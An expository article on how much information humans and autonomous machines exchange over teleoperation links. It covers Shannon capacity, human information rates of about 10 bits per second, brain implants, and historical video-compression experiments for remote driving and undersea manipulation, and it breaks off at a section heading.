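# Human-machine information interfaces: how much data people and autonomous systems need, and what this means for oversight

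## What bandwidth means when a person supervises a machine

A human-machine interface is the set of displays, controls and messages through which a person and a machine exchange information. When the two are far apart, the interface runs over a communication link. People use such links for work that is dangerous, distant or expensive to reach. The National Research Council's *Telerobotics* (1995), a survey of robots under remote human control, listed undersea inspection, assembly in space, nuclear decommissioning and bomb disposal. People have since begun to operate road vehicles remotely too. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes remote operators as a way to run driverless services now, because current driving automation cannot handle every traffic situation that a human driver can.

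One claim about human-machine interfaces is that people need more bandwidth than machines do. An operator gets live video, for example, while another computer could often work from a short list of positions and speeds. Engineers use "bandwidth" for four different quantities, so whether the claim holds depends on which one is measured, and where along the path from the sensor to the operator's hand.

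### Bits, entropy and capacity

A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. A choice among four equally likely possibilities takes two bits, among eight takes three, and among M takes log₂ M. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) built the theory of communication on this measure and deliberately left out meaning, treating a message only as one selection from a set of possible messages. A bit that reports whether a child is standing in the road therefore counts the same as a bit that reports a coin toss.

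Possibilities are seldom equally likely. For the general case Shannon defined entropy, the average uncertainty before a message arrives:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible message, and the sum runs over all of them. With two possible messages, H reaches its maximum of one bit when each has a probability of one half, and falls to zero when one of them is certain. Suppose a remote operator answers "go" or "wait" to a vehicle that has stopped. If both answers are equally common, each reply carries one bit. If the operator answers "go" 99 times in 100, the average reply carries only 0.08 bits. The rare "wait" still carries log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, so the average over a whole shift is a poor guide to how much information that reply carries.

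*The Value of Interaction in Data Intelligence* (Chen, 2018) applies the same arithmetic to what computers receive from their users. A choice among three items on a television menu carries 1.58 bits if viewers pick them equally often and 0.52 bits if they pick one of them 90% of the time. Choosing from a menu with one item carries no information, and neither does clicking "OK" when it is the only button, except for what the timing of the click may reveal.

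The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which it can carry bits with as few errors as one likes. For a channel with limited signal power and random thermal noise, Shannon proved that

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz (cycles per second), S is the average signal power and N is the average noise power in that band. A radio channel 10 million hertz wide, with a signal 15 times as strong as the noise, can carry 10 million × log₂ 16, or 40 million bits per second. Doubling the band at the same signal-to-noise ratio doubles the capacity. Reaching the same 80 million through power alone takes a ratio of 255, which means a signal 17 times stronger.

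A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry per second, and the actual flow may be far lower. Shannon gives the example of a teletype with 32 symbols, each worth five bits. At n symbols per second, its capacity is 5n bits per second regardless of the text, but ordinary English carries less because, by Shannon's estimate, it is about half redundant. Capacity also doesn't account for delay. Shannon's proof approaches capacity by coding long stretches of signal at once, and a receiver has to wait for the end of a stretch before decoding it. This wait hardly matters for a file transfer, but it can matter more than the bit rate to someone steering a machine.

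### Four quantities under one name

Radio engineers mean by bandwidth the B in Shannon's formula, a range of frequencies in hertz.

Network engineers usually use "bandwidth" to mean the data rate, which is the number of bits a link carries per second, whether or not anyone uses them. *Performance requirements*, part of a specification for drones on 5G mobile networks, sets a rate of 2 million bits per second for video that helps a person control a drone within sight, and 4 million when the drone is out of sight.

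The information rate is the number of bits per second that change what the receiver does or knows. Shannon calculated it by subtracting the uncertainty that remains after a signal arrives from the uncertainty before it. A video stream that leaves an operator as unsure as before has an information rate of zero for that operator, whatever its data rate. Chen calculated how much the two rates can differ for an ordinary mouse. For a two-button mouse moving over a patch of screen 128 pixels square, each reading takes 16 bits, and the computer takes 100 readings a second. A user who spends two seconds picking one of four options generates 3,200 bits of data, but the choice itself accounts for only two of them, or about 0.06%. Chen calls the mouse's data rate its bandwidth, which is confusing in this context.

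Control engineers use "bandwidth" to mean how quickly a system can follow change. It is again a range in hertz, over which the system's response stays above about 71% of its normal strength. Latency, the delay between an event and its arrival at the other end of a link, limits this range, and a higher data rate does not help unless it also shortens the delay. *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* treats delay as a cap on the bandwidth of the loop from machine to operator and back, and supports this analysis with a tracking experiment using a human operator. For example, if a machine sways once a second and the loop takes half a second, each correction arrives half a cycle late and pushes the machine further the way it is already going.

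*Telesystems* (Murphy, 2019), a set of lecture slides on robotics, describes the crash of the uncrewed aircraft DarkStar. Its satellite relay added a seven-second lag, and even experts could not take over in time when it got into trouble. Murphy also blames the display, which engineers had built for diagnosing faults and not for flying, so the crash does not isolate the effect of latency. But with a seven-second lag, an operator reacting to the screen cannot damp any sway that completes a cycle in 14 seconds or less, however sharp the picture.

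### One frame and one decision

A vehicle has stopped behind a delivery van, and its camera sends the operator a colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. Each pixel takes 24 bits, eight each for red, green and blue, so the uncompressed image holds 1,920 × 1,080 × 24 bits, or about 49.8 million. The operator looks at it and decides whether the vehicle should go or wait, a decision that holds at most one bit.

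Part of the gap arises because the 49.8 million bits are a count of stored data, while the one bit is a measure of information. Neighbouring pixels and successive frames are mostly alike, so software can discard most of the data and leave a usable picture. The video in the drone specification, for example, has 480 lines and 30 frames per second. At a width of 640 pixels, that would be 221 million bits per second uncompressed, but the specification allows 2 million, less than 1% of that. An operator who watches this compressed video for ten seconds before answering still receives 20 million bits and sends back one bit.

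The operator needed more than one bit of information to give a one-bit reply. Shannon pointed out that engineers must design a communication system for every message that might be sent, since they cannot know in advance which one will be. Similarly, nobody knows beforehand which pixels will show the cyclist coming round the van. A supervisor's situation awareness, meaning a correct grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, has to cover much more than the reply expresses.

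The operator's reply sometimes adds information that is not in the picture. Chen starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem that automatic processing of data can lose information but never add any. A person can add information by bringing in knowledge from elsewhere. For example, an operator who knows that a street market closes this road on Saturdays can supply a bit that no analysis of the picture would yield.

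### The four channels

Murphy divides a remotely operated system into seven parts. The operator has a display and a control device. The machine has sensors, a controller, effectors (the parts that act on the world, such as wheels or arms) and a power supply. A communication link connects the two sides. Information moves among these parts along four channels.

The *sensor channel* runs from the sensors to the onboard computer, usually over a short cable. At 30 frames per second, one camera of the kind just described sends about 1.5 billion bits of uncompressed video per second.

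The *station link* runs from the machine to the operator's workplace. For a vehicle or a drone, this is the wireless part of the connection, where Shannon's formula limits the data rate and compression helps most. Shi and colleagues note that software at the workplace may alter the sensor data again before a monitor displays it.

The *display channel* runs from the screen to the person. The screen may light up two million pixels 30 times a second, but they hold no more information about the scene than the station link delivered, because Shannon also proved that this sort of processing cannot raise the entropy of what passes through it. A better monitor therefore cannot restore detail that the compressor discarded. The person is the tighter limit, acting on information at a tiny fraction of the screen's data rate. In the model of human information processing that Shi and colleagues adopt,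 some of the loss occurs before conscious perception, through selective attention such as where the eyes turn.

The *command channel* runs from the person back to the machine. Its load depends on what the operator has to express. Choosing one of four options takes two bits. By Chen's count, a freehand path of up to 20 points on a 512-by-512-pixel canvas can carry slightly more than 360 bits if every path is equally likely. Real paths carry less because people draw smooth lines.

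The same scheme applies to a software agent, an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools. Its sensor channel brings in files and web pages, and its supervisor reads text, whereas a vehicle's operator watches video.

### Modes of operation

What crosses these channels distinguishes the main ways of running a machine from a distance.

| Mode | Sensor channel | Station link | Display channel | Command channel |
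|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | Little, beyond what keeps the machine stable | Live view of the scene, with low latency | The whole scene, continuously | Steering, speed and braking, moment by moment |
| Supervisory control | Everything the machine needs to act | Continual reports, with video if wanted | Progress and signs of trouble | Goals, corrections, an occasional stop |
| Remote assistance | Everything the machine needs to act | A request and the data needed to answer it | One situation at a time | An answer, advice or permission |
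| Full autonomy | Everything the machine needs to act | Nothing during the task, results afterwards | The results | The task, once |

In direct teleoperation, a person steers a distant machine moment by moment. When the machine is a road vehicle, the standards body SAE International calls this remote driving and defines it as performing some or all of the driving in real time. In supervisory control, a person sets goals and watches while the machine carries out the actions. Murphy uses "supervisory control" more loosely, for the whole range from manual control of an unseen robot to autonomy, but also quotes a narrower definition by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, in which operators give directives intermittently and receive information continually. Murphy adds that an absence of news can count as information, though this is true only if the operator can tell a broken link from a working one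 with nothing to report.

Remote assistance means that a person answers a machine's questions or gives it advice while the machine stays in control of its own motion. Under SAE's definition, it is triggered when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage. The British standards body BSI (2023) excludes driving, fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention. A remote assistant can therefore take some seconds to reply, so latency matters far less than it does for a remote driver.

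Researchers disagree on where remote driving ends and remote assistance begins. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of ways to guide automated vehicles through road works, mentions a range of techniques from direct control to "perception modification", in which the operator corrects the vehicle's interpretation of its surroundings. Trajectory guidance, in which the operator supplies a path and the vehicle drives it, falls between the two. An earlier taxonomy classed it as remote driving, but *Introducing ROADS* classes it as assistance. Shi and colleagues propose classifying such cases by how the vehicle's own software processes what the control centre sends. That seems a better test than counting bits, since a drawn path may contain more bits than a second of steering.

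They also report remote intervention, a category that fits neither definition. The operator doesn't drive but overrides the automation by releasing the vehicle, ordering a safe stop or switching the system off. A stop order needs about one bit, but its value depends on how soon it arrives and whether the operator noticed that it was needed.

A machine can pass through several modes in one trip. In 1995, Carnegie Mellon University's NavLab vehicle travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego, about 98% of the way autonomously. People shared or took over control for some stretches, such as getting on and off the interstate, so Murphy calls the trip autonomous but not fully autonomous.

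### Where people need the wider interface

The claim that people need broader data interfaces than machines is false for the sensor channel, where an onboard computer receives several hundred times as much data from one uncompressed camera as the drone specification allots to a human operator. The claim is also false for the command channel, where a few bits from a person can redirect a machine for minutes. For the display channel, the answer depends on whether "bandwidth" means the screen's data rate, which is very high, or the person's information rate, which is low.

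The claim has some merit for the station link. A person who has to judge an unfamiliar scene needs video, which takes millions of bits per second, while a machine that accepts another machine's conclusions needs only those conclusions. But this comparison changes both the receiver and the job. A remote computer that had to check the vehicle's perception from scratch would also need the video, and might need it less compressed than a person would.

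## How much information a person can take in and act on

Psychologists began to measure people as communication channels soon after Shannon published his theory. They presented a signal chosen at random from a known set, recorded the person's response, and calculated how much the response reduced uncertainty about the signal. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* reports that, across many studies, people asked to identify the signal averaged about 2.5 bits per judgement, enough to tell about six alternatives apart. Researchers must also time the judgements to calculate an information rate.

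In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) gathered timed performances from almost a century of experiments and from competition records. They concluded that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits per second, whatever the task.

### Typing and blindfolded cube solving

Zheng and Meister define the information rate of behaviour as

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the entropy of the actions a person might take in the next second. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the context C, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. When a typist copies a manuscript without mistakes, the manuscript determines every keystroke, so H(A|C) is zero and the information rate is the entropy of the text typed each second.

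An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. At 5 characters a word, this makes 10 keystrokes a second. If the typist chose among 30 equally likely keys, each keystroke would carry 4.9 bits, for a total of 49 bits per second. But English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, according to an estimate Shannon made in 1951. (Shannon's earlier figure of half redundancy ignored patterns longer than about eight letters.) The typist's information rate is therefore

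2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Expert typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, which suggests that they rely on this predictability. They are also unusually fast. In a study of 168,000 volunteers cited by The New York Times (2024), the average speed was 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second by the same arithmetic.

To find out whether the fingers limit typing speed, Zheng and Meister separated perception from movement by looking at competitors who study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. In 2023, Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds, about 5.5 of which he spent inspecting the cube. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Competitors usually spend about as long inspecting as solving, which suggests that the hands are not much slower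 than perception.

Cherry also had to remember the cube, so short-term memory may have limited his speed. Zheng and Meister tested this with a contest in which players memorise a shuffled deck of cards and hold the order in mind for several minutes. The record holder needed 12.74 seconds to take in one of about 2²²⁶ possible orders, which gives 17.7 bits per second. Having to remember for longer had not lowered the rate. But these are world records, and ordinary people doing unfamiliar work are probably slower. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (2016), Wu, Dufford and colleagues varied how unpredictable their stimuli were and how long each stayed visible. From the resulting errors, they estimated that people can select and prioritise information at only 3 to 4 bits per second.

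### How far the estimates spread

The rates that Zheng and Meister list differ by a factor of ten.

| Activity | Information rate (bits per second) |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Reacting to one of several lamps | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Moving the hand between targets | 10–12 |
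| Inspecting a cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

Some of these estimates are rough. For Tetris, Zheng and Meister assume 36 possible placements for each piece and three or four pieces a second, which gives 16 to 21 bits per second rather than 7. For StarCraft, they calculate 16.7 bits per second at the height of a battle.

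The three highest entries depend heavily on how researchers count. The figure for speech comes from counting sounds. Moore (2025), in a paper on comparing animal and human communication, sets it beside a word-based estimate of only about 13 bits per second. Zheng and Meister also get 13 bits per second for a narrator speaking 160 words a minute, using the same 1 bit per character as for the typist.

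For reading, they assume each pause of the eyes lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in seven to nine new letters. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives a measured reading speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction. At 5 characters a word and 1 bit a character, that is about 20 bits per second, well below the range in the table.

The estimate for object recognition rests on a 1956 experiment in which 50 people saw 16 line drawings for half a second, and most could name two. Picking one noun out of a vocabulary of a thousand takes about 10 bits, so two nouns per half second of viewing is 40 bits per second. But this calculation leaves out the time people needed to name the drawings, and a supervisor could not keep up that rate for a minute.

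With these corrections, most of the figures fall between 5 and 20 bits per second, so the estimate of 10 is right to an order of magnitude but is not a fixed value.

### The Hick-Hyman and Fitts laws

Two laws from the 1950s describe how long people take over choices and movements. The Hick-Hyman law gives the average time to react to one of several signals:

RT = a + bH

RT is the reaction time and H is the entropy of the signals, which equals log₂ n for n equally likely signals. The constant a is the time that does not depend on the choice, such as the time a nerve signal takes to reach the finger, and b is the extra time per bit.

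In 1952, William Hick had people watch between two and ten lamps that flashed in random order and press the key belonging to each one. Reaction times rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment a year later, measured the choice in bits and found that reaction time rose in a straight line with the number of bits. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* notes the surprising implication that people process information at the same rate in easy and hard versions of the task. Zheng and Meister put this rate at about 5 bits per second, so each additional bit adds about 0.2 seconds to the reaction time. Choosing among eight equally likely buttons rather than two involves two more bits, so an operator takes about 0.4 seconds longer.

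Hick had treated the movement itself as constant. Paul Fitts varied it, and found that

MT = a + b log₂(2D/W)

MT is the movement time, D is the distance to the centre of the target and W is the target's width. The logarithm is the index of difficulty, in bits. A target 2 centimetres wide and 16 centimetres away has an index of log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Halving the width or doubling the distance adds one bit.

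In Fitts's original experiments, published in 1954, practised participants moved their forearms back and forth between confined targets as fast as they could. Fitts divided the index of difficulty by the movement time to get a rate in bits per second. In bursts of about 20 seconds, participants reached 10 to 12 bits per second in all four versions of the task.

Designers of computer interfaces use this kind of arithmetic to predict response times. *Interactive Inference* (2025) describes one such method, the Model Human Processor, which multiplies the information in a task by a measured constant. The laws apply to people who are waiting for a signal and know what each response means, so they don't predict how long a supervisor takes to notice an unexpected hazard.

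### A billion bits per second at the senses

Zheng and Meister contrast the 10 bits per second of behaviour with about 10⁹ bits per second at the senses. Most of this comes from the cones, the cells in the eye that provide daylight vision. A cone's signal has a bandwidth of about 20 hertz and a range about 100 times as large as its noise. Signal power is then 10,000 times noise power, and Shannon's capacity formula gives 20 × log₂ 10,000, or about 270 bits per second. The 6 million cones in one eye have a combined capacity of 1.6 billion bits per second. The rounded sensory figure of 10⁹ is 100 million times the rate of behaviour.

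This ratio exaggerates the gap because it compares sensory capacity with the actual rate of behaviour. Neighbouring cones mostly receive similar light, and Zheng and Meister acknowledge that sensory cells rarely work at full capacity. The ratio also depends on where in the visual system one measures. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so if each carried 50 impulses a second at 2 bits an impulse, the nerve could carry 100 million bits per second. Xie and Alanwar cite a lower estimate of 10 million, which researchers scaled up from recordings of guinea pig retinas. Even this lower estimate is a million times the rate of behaviour.

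The gap is still unexplained. The eye and the early visual areas of the brain work on many parts of an image at once, while deliberate thought seems to handle one task at a time. At a party, for instance, people can follow any one of several conversations but not all of them. Zheng and Meister reject the usual explanation that the brain lacks the resources for more, since a realistic simulation of simple decisions needs only about 2,000 neurons. They suggest that much of the brain may serve to switch quickly between different sets of 10 bits, as when a driver looks from the road to the mirror to the speedometer. A person who watches several machines has to switch among them in the same way.

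The low figure conflicts with people's impression that they see a whole scene in sharp detail at a glance. Zheng and Meister attribute this impression to how easily people move their eyes. Resolution and colour vision fall off steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze, but people find detail wherever they look and assume they were seeing it all along. A remote operator may therefore feel that they see all of a wide screen while taking in only a small part of it.

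### Deciding what counts as a different action

The information rate of behaviour depends on how finely a researcher divides the behaviour into distinct actions. In Zheng and Meister's example of scratching a toe, measuring the movement in microns distinguishes far more actions than measuring it in centimetres, so the entropy rises even though the person does nothing more. They address this by counting only differences that affect the task. In typing, pressing a different key changes the text, but pressing the same key after 91 or 92 milliseconds does not, so they treat the timing as noise.

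Counting only the differences that matter to a task makes measurement possible, but the result then depends partly on the task. Small differences in timing that mean nothing in a typed letter can matter in a piano performance. Xie and Alanwar note that the figure of 39 bits per second for speech leaves out the speaker's tone, emotion and identity. A colleague on the radio learns more from an operator who shouts "stop" than from one who murmurs it, even though the word is the same.

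Zheng and Meister also leave out activities, such as dancing, where they could not define a correct result. Their survey is therefore evidence of a limit only for tasks with clear right answers. The questions a machine's supervisor faces often have right answers too, but the supervisor may first have to work out which question to ask.

### Movement without deliberation

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them, he said, would give "a vastly higher bit rate". According to Xie and Alanwar, Sauerbrei and his colleague Pruszynski later argued in a published comment that this unconscious control engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei nevertheless found the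 argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

It is unclear how much higher the rate would be. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle calculates that a simple description of posture takes about 465 bits per second, based on 14 joints with 10 possible positions each, recorded 10 times a second (14 × log₂ 10 × 10). But this calculation treats every combination of positions as equally likely. Real joints move together, and most postures follow closely from the one before, so the information rate of controlling a body could be much lower than this data rate for describing one.

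Zheng and Meister's reply is more about learning than movement. They consider kittens raised seeing only stripes within about 20 degrees of vertical, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Even if the kittens' brains had fully absorbed this environment, they would have gained log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, by narrowing the possible angles from 180 degrees to 40. In an interview for Neith's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Meister accepted that unconscious processing might be faster in principle but said there was "no actual known counterexample".

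This doesn't settle Sauerbrei's point, since a kitten's visual development has little to do with catching one's balance. Zheng and Meister do offer one piece of evidence about automatic movement. They calculated only 0.62 bits per second from published recordings of a tethered fly turning in response to a moving scene. But the recordings covered one direction of turning, and a fly in free flight controls several at once.

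The estimate of 10 bits per second is most reliable for the deliberate parts of supervision, such as reading a report, choosing an answer or deciding to stop a machine. It may be too low for direct teleoperation, where a practised driver makes many small steering corrections without thinking.

### Could a brain implant widen the channel?

A brain-computer interface records signals from the brain and translates them into commands for a device. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, developed one for people with paralysis, but Musk has also proposed that healthy people use it to keep up with AI. In a 2018 interview that Zheng and Meister quote, he said the problem was bandwidth: "You just can't communicate through your fingers." On this view, people think much faster than they can type or speak, and a direct link to the brain would let them communicate the rest of their thoughts and allow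 a "symbiosis" with AI.

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through a brain-computer link at about 10 bits per second, and could just as well use a telephone. Their evidence is good for tasks that people perform, since perception and movement are about equally slow. It is weaker for pure thought. They cite the game Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of something and another tries to identify it by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. A correct guess suggests that the first player chose among about a million things within a few seconds, but it doesn't show how much else passed through that player's mind.

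Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, accepts that a faster internal stream remains possible and asks what it would take to get it out. Jiang separates three levels that the word "bandwidth" tends to merge:

- *Interface capacity* is how many neural signals a device can record or stimulate, which depends on the number of electrodes, their coverage and their resolution.
- *Decodable neural states* are the patterns that software can tell apart in those signals.
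- *Confirmed expression* is what the user selects, recognises and authorises as a message or command.

More capacity at one level can help the next, but less than proportionally. For example, people's brains prepare words they decide not to say and movements they cancel. An implant that detects these gains information about its user, even though the user has communicated nothing. Jiang therefore expects large early gains as implants bypass damaged nerves and decode signals more accurately, then diminishing returns as the user's own choosing and confirming become the limit.

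Additional electrodes can still be useful. Angle, who writes for the implant company Paradromics, compares the problem to that of a speed camera, which needs a high-resolution image to read a number plate, even though the plate number takes only a few dozen bits to send. Similarly, an implant may have to record a lot of noisy brain activity to recover a command of a few bits.

Recent trials fit this pattern. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports Neuralink's figures from January 2026. According to the company, able-bodied people using a mouse reach 8 to 10 bits per second, and several of its participants have exceeded that range, one of them within a week. This is a remarkable result for people who cannot move their hands, but it is still about the speed of a hand on a mouse and gives no sign that the brain can send out information many times faster.

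Other methods are slower. Live in the Future's *110 Characters Per Minute, 1.6% Errors* describes two participants in the BrainGate research programme who typed by attempting finger movements. One had 384 electrodes and reached 110 characters a minute, and the other had 128 and reached 47. At 1 bit per character, these speeds are 1.8 and 0.8 bits per second. The first participant had three times as many electrodes and typed 2.3 times as fast, but two people with different medical conditions are not enough to establish how speed depends on the number of electrodes. The same article reports that an implant decoding attempted speech reached 78 words a minute in 2023, or about 6.5 bits per second.

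The mouse figure varies with the test. In a 2026 pointing trial based on Fitts's method, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for the mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 for Brainfingers, a headband that needs no surgery. A claim that an implant beats a mouse therefore means little unless both were measured the same way.

Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits per second for the company's implant, over 20 times the first results from systems such as Neuralink's. But this benchmark measures how much information the device can transfer, which belongs to Jiang's first two levels. Neuralink's participants were choosing where to move a cursor, so the two results are not comparable.

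Prediction is another way to get more out of a slow channel. Zheng and Meister imagine a paralysed person who tells a robot "sip beer" and leaves the details to the machine. Jiang notes that software that predicts words can also reduce the number of selections a user has to make. The user's information rate stays the same, but each bit gets more done. However, the software makes more of the choices, and a user who confirms a whole sentence with one click exercises less control over it than one who spells it out.

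Helping people output information much faster would solve only half of Musk's problem, because keeping up with an AI also means understanding what it reports. The eyes already deliver at least a million times more information than a person acts on. Angle argues for high-capacity implants but agrees that more sensory input is unlikely to speed up thought. Angle values these implants for restoring sight and movement as people experience them, which is a good reason to build them. Carefully choosing which few bits to show on the screen would do more to help a supervisor follow a fast machine.

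## Why operators are sent far more data than they use

Before a screen can show only the few bits that matter, a person or a program has to find them in everything the sensors record. If the vehicle's software does this, the results can be small enough to send over a very narrow link, but a distant operator has to receive the raw data first. The usual argument that a machine under human control needs a wider link is based on this difference. The argument has five steps, each with its own weak point.

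1. *Someone must select what matters from what the sensors record.* This is hard to dispute, since one camera produces over a billion bits per second and a person acts on about 10. But the selecting can happen in stages. An engineer who decides where a camera points has already left out most of the scene.
2. *In direct teleoperation, the operator does the selecting.* The operator does only the last part. Compression software has by then discarded most of the camera's data, using general rules about which losses people tend not to notice.
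3. *Everything that might matter must therefore cross the link.* Nobody knows in advance where a cyclist will appear, so this seems to follow. However, operators may manage with a much poorer picture than the camera takes, and they can ask for detail in one part of it.
4. *A machine that selects on board sends only results.* This is enough as long as the machine selects well. A list of detected objects cannot show a supervisor what the machine overlooked.
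5. *A machine under human control therefore needs the wider link.* The steps above show only that a machine needs a wider link when the selecting happens at the far end. They don't show that a computer in the operator's chair would need less.

To test the claim that everything that might matter must be sent over the link, researchers degrade the video step by step and note when operators fail.

### Frames, pixels and greys

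Some of the earliest tests were for underwater robots, which communicate by sound when they have no cable. According to Ranadive (1979), in *Video Resolution, Frame Rate and Grayscale Tradeoffs under Limited Bandwidth*, sound links of the time carried about 30,000 bits per second at short range and 3,000 over longer distances. The data rate of uncompressed video is

data rate = frames per second × pixels per frame × bits per pixel

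Four bits per pixel give 16 grey levels. At that depth, a television picture of 512 by 512 pixels at 30 frames per second takes 31 million bits per second, about a thousand times what the best of these links could carry.

At a fixed data rate, raising the frame rate, resolution or number of greys means lowering at least one of the other two. A link of 50,000 bits per second, for example, can send a picture of 128 by 128 pixels with 16 greys every 1.3 seconds. Halving the width and height allows three frames per second, and also cutting the greys to four allows six.

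Ranadive had two people use a remotely controlled mechanical arm for tasks such as removing a nut, and varied the three quantities separately. The best picture, at 28 frames per second, required 1.8 million bits per second. Ranadive then drew curves through the settings that gave equal performance and compared them with curves of equal data rate, which shows which settings give the best performance at a given data rate.

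When the two operators first saw the degraded picture, they refused to believe they could work with it, but they worked satisfactorily at 50,000 bits per second, less than 3% of the starting rate. They tolerated much deeper cuts in frame rate and grey levels than in resolution, but if any of the three fell too low, they could not do the task at all. A later account, *Video framerate, resolution and grayscale tradeoffs for undersea telemanipulator* (Ranadive and Sheridan, 1981), limited the conclusion to well-trained operators doing familiar tasks. An operator who already knows where the nut is needs the picture only to guide the arm, so very little of the scene might matter.

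Current systems often have several cameras sharing the limited capacity of one link. *TAMS* (2026) describes an experiment in which 16 people, most of them new to teleoperation, worked with three camera views while software divided a fixed video data rate among the views in different ways.

### Driving on 64,000 bits per second

Driving is a harder test because the scene keeps changing. Schoeneman's *Land vehicle teleoperation under conditions of reduced video resolution* describes tests at Sandia National Laboratories in which people drove a remote vehicle as the video's resolution and frame rate fell. The drivers' comments and the test results suggested that operators could manage with 1/28 of the data rate of standard video. The comments are uncertain evidence, though, because Ranadive's operators had badly misjudged what they could do.

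A team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory went much further. Black-and-white television took 60 million bits per second, and the military radios of the day carried 16,000 to 64,000. *Remote Driving with Reduced Bandwidth Communication* (DePiero, Noell and Gee, 1992) describes the team's system, which compressed each frame by a factor of about 125 and sent about four frames per second instead of 30. This cut the data rate almost a thousandfold, to 64,000 bits per second. In a demonstration in April 1992, an operator used the system to drive a military truck at up to 15 miles per hour on a bumpy dirt track. The picture was about a second old, so at top speed the truck was nearly 7 metres ahead of where it appeared to be.

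Part of the saving came from *foveated video*, which keeps fine detail in only one region of the picture. It is named after the fovea, the small area of the retina responsible for sharp vision. The Oak Ridge software split each image into four layers, from broad shapes to fine detail, and cropped them to rectangles of different sizes around the same point, so the picture grew blurrier towards the edges. The operator could move the sharp region while driving. Five preset modes also let the operator trade detail for a higher frame rate, or accept more blur around the sharp region to make it larger.

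With foveated video, the operator still selects what matters, but only the selected part is sent in full detail. The disadvantage is that looking somewhere else takes longer. A driver in a car can glance at a shape by the roadside in a fraction of a second, but an Oak Ridge driver had to move the sharp region and wait about a second for the new detail. A small object might also have been too blurred to attract the driver's attention. DePiero and colleagues suggested adding software to detect nearby obstacles, which would have done some of the selecting on the truck. Their demonstration showed that people could drive this way, but it was not a controlled experiment and did not measure how often they would have missed something.

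Claims of even larger reductions should be treated with care. *High-ratio bandwidth reduction of video imagery for teleoperation* (Shires, Holly and Harnden, 1993) describes a system that cut the data rate by a factor of 2,250. It compressed each frame by a factor of 25, sent one frame every three seconds, and filled each gap with 89 synthesised frames. The result looks like smooth video, but a synthesised frame cannot show anything that entered the scene after the last real one, so a person who steps out just after a real frame stays invisible for up to three seconds. The Oak Ridge team tried a milder method, refreshing the edges of objects before the rest of the picture to make the motion look smoother. They had to switch it off in the field because bumps in the track left false traces in the image.

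### Recognising a target and pointing a camera

The US Army wanted low data rates for its remotely piloted aircraft because high-bandwidth video links are easier to jam. Its contractors measured two parts of the operator's job separately: recognising a target and pointing the camera at it.

*Video Bandwidth Reduction/Compression Research for the Army Remotely Piloted Vehicle System* (Agin, Hershberger and Lukosevicius, 1980) reports a simulator study in which operators viewed tanks, trucks and jeeps in video compressed to between 6 and 0.4 bits per pixel. The study measured how large a target had to appear on the screen before the operator detected or recognised it. Compression to about 2 bits per pixel, a third of the original, caused no appreciable loss in performance. Stronger compression made single vehicles harder to find but did not affect the detection of vehicles in groups of ten.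 This supports the worry behind sending all the data, that operators might otherwise miss something, since a lone pedestrian is more like a single vehicle than a group of ten.

Frame rate hardly affected how well operators recognised targets, but a low rate slowed them when they had to point the camera. *Application of Operator Video Bandwidth Compression/Reduction Research to RPV System Design* (Hershberger and Farnochi, 1981) reviewed 19 technical reports. In one, operators recognised targets as well at one frame every four seconds as at 7.5 frames per second, once the researchers had subtracted the wait for the first picture. Centring a target, however, took operators 16 seconds at 30 frames per second and 61 seconds at about one frame per second.

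Agin and colleagues tested frame rates as low as one frame every eight seconds. At that rate, operators using two ordinary types of control centred the target in only 8% and 21% of trials, often because they overshot and lost it. With a third type, called image motion compensation, they centred it every time. This control held the view steady over the ground, and symbols on the screen immediately showed where the camera was pointing and where the next frame would be centred. The operators needed quick feedback on their commands, and the display could provide most of it without more frames from the aircraft.

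The amount of compression is a poor guide to how well people will perform. Hershberger and Farnochi cite a case in which a picture of 256 by 256 pixels at 1 bit per pixel worked far better than one of 512 by 512 pixels at 0.5 bits per pixel, even though the second needed twice the data rate.

All of these results are evidence that operators who know what they are looking for don't need to be sent everything that might matter. The evidence is weaker for a driver in city traffic, who has to notice things nobody has named in advance. Engineers also can't apply the old ratios to today's video streams, because modern compression already makes most of the same savings.

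### Moving and waiting

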